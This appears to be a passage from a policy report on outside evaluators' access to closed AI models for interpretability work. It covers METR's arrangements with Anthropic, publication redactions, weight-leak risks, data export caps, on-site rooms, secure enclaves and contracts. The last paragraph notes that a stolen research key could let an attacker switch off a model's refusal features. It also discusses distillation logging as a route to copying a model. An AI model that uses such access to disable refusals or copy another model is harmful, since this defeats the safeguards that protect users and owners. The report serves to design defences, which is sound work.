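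It isn't clear whether those tools include any for interpretability. They might, because Anthropic's researchers have used descriptions of activations to audit a model before release, and a team with similar access could reasonably expect the same tools. Even then, the team might not be able to trace circuits, since Anthropic may no longer train transcoders for its new models. The record up to January 2026 contains no case of outsiders running white-box tests on a closed model, and it is unclear whether the METR arrangement has changed that.

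Companies decide whether to grant any of this access. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Access can also be less useful if nobody can repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a circuit-tracing test would require the company to keep the same model and transcoder available.

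### What evaluators may publish

Under the October terms, as Сизов describes them, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it considers them justified.

The architecture category could affect circuit tracing directly, because a graph with exact layer numbers reveals something about how many layers the model has, and a published transcoder reveals the length of the model's vectors. METR could probably still publish the main features and their connections with the layer numbers removed. Other researchers could then follow the explanation but would have trouble checking whether it leaves out a step, because that check involves changing individual layers.

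Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

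For this assessment, METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the company's use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessment didn't concern the inside of a model. METR took no payment. The work began in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain why its redaction terms were broader.

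When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to supply the full report or the missing information. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of 4 December, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." If a company treated attribution graphs the same way, an evaluator could examine the error terms and test the edges, but the public might see only the evaluator's conclusion.

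### Comparing safeguards

The most basic protection is to keep the weights on the owner's machines, as all three interface designs do. Hurel and colleagues recall that when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, the whole model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the recipients had not prevented the leak, and Meta couldn't take the copies back.

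Keeping the weights on the owner's machines doesn't prevent someone from training a copy of the model on the recordings. The owner could reduce that risk by limiting how much data leaves those machines. Gemma 2 2B's weights take up about 5 gigabytes. If the owner of a model that size capped total outgoing data at the size of the weights, a researcher could export the recordings for about 22,000 tokens, far short of the billion needed to train a transcoder. The gradients for a single graph could also exceed the limit. But the researcher could still export about 2,500 pruned graphs of 2 megabytes each.

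For a model with 530 billion parameters, whose weights take up about a terabyte, the same rule would allow 100,000 graphs even at 10 megabytes each. Such a limit therefore rules out design A but allows extensive use of B and C. Smaller outputs can still reveal the architecture or help someone imitate the model's behaviour, so the limit isn't a complete defence.

Some safeguards that Hurel and colleagues recommend would interfere with circuit tracing unless the parties agreed on exceptions. They suggest contracts that forbid "distillation-style" data logging, meaning the collection of outputs that someone could use to train a copy. Recording every MLP over a billion tokens looks like this kind of logging. They also recommend that companies review patterns in evaluators' queries, and the thousands of related backward passes behind one graph might well look suspicious. Designs B and C would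 largely avoid these conflicts.

On-site work lets a researcher look at raw activations, debug the software and check error terms in the owner's building, without taking any data home. Charnock and colleagues mention secure reading rooms, escorts and background checks, which other industries use routinely. A visitor could still leave knowing how many layers the model has, but without the 240 terabytes of recordings. However, on-site work suits only a few selected evaluators and excludes most researchers.

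Secure enclaves are a technical alternative to a locked room. These protected areas of a computer can hide data even from the people who operate it. In principle, a researcher could use one to run a private transcoder beside a private model without either side seeing the other's vectors. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably for large computations. They are more realistic for tracing a few prompts than for training a CLT.

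Contracts can cover leaks that technical limits can't stop, such as a researcher telling a competitor about the architecture. They can also require evaluators to delete data, report breaches and give up access on a fixed date. But contracts mostly work by making people liable after a leak, which can't make the owner's secrets private again. They also do little to stop an outside attacker from breaking into the evaluator's systems, so the owner has to consider the evaluator's security.

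METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A stolen key to a research interface could let an attacker read activations and switch off refusal features, so such keys should expire automatically and work only from approved machines.
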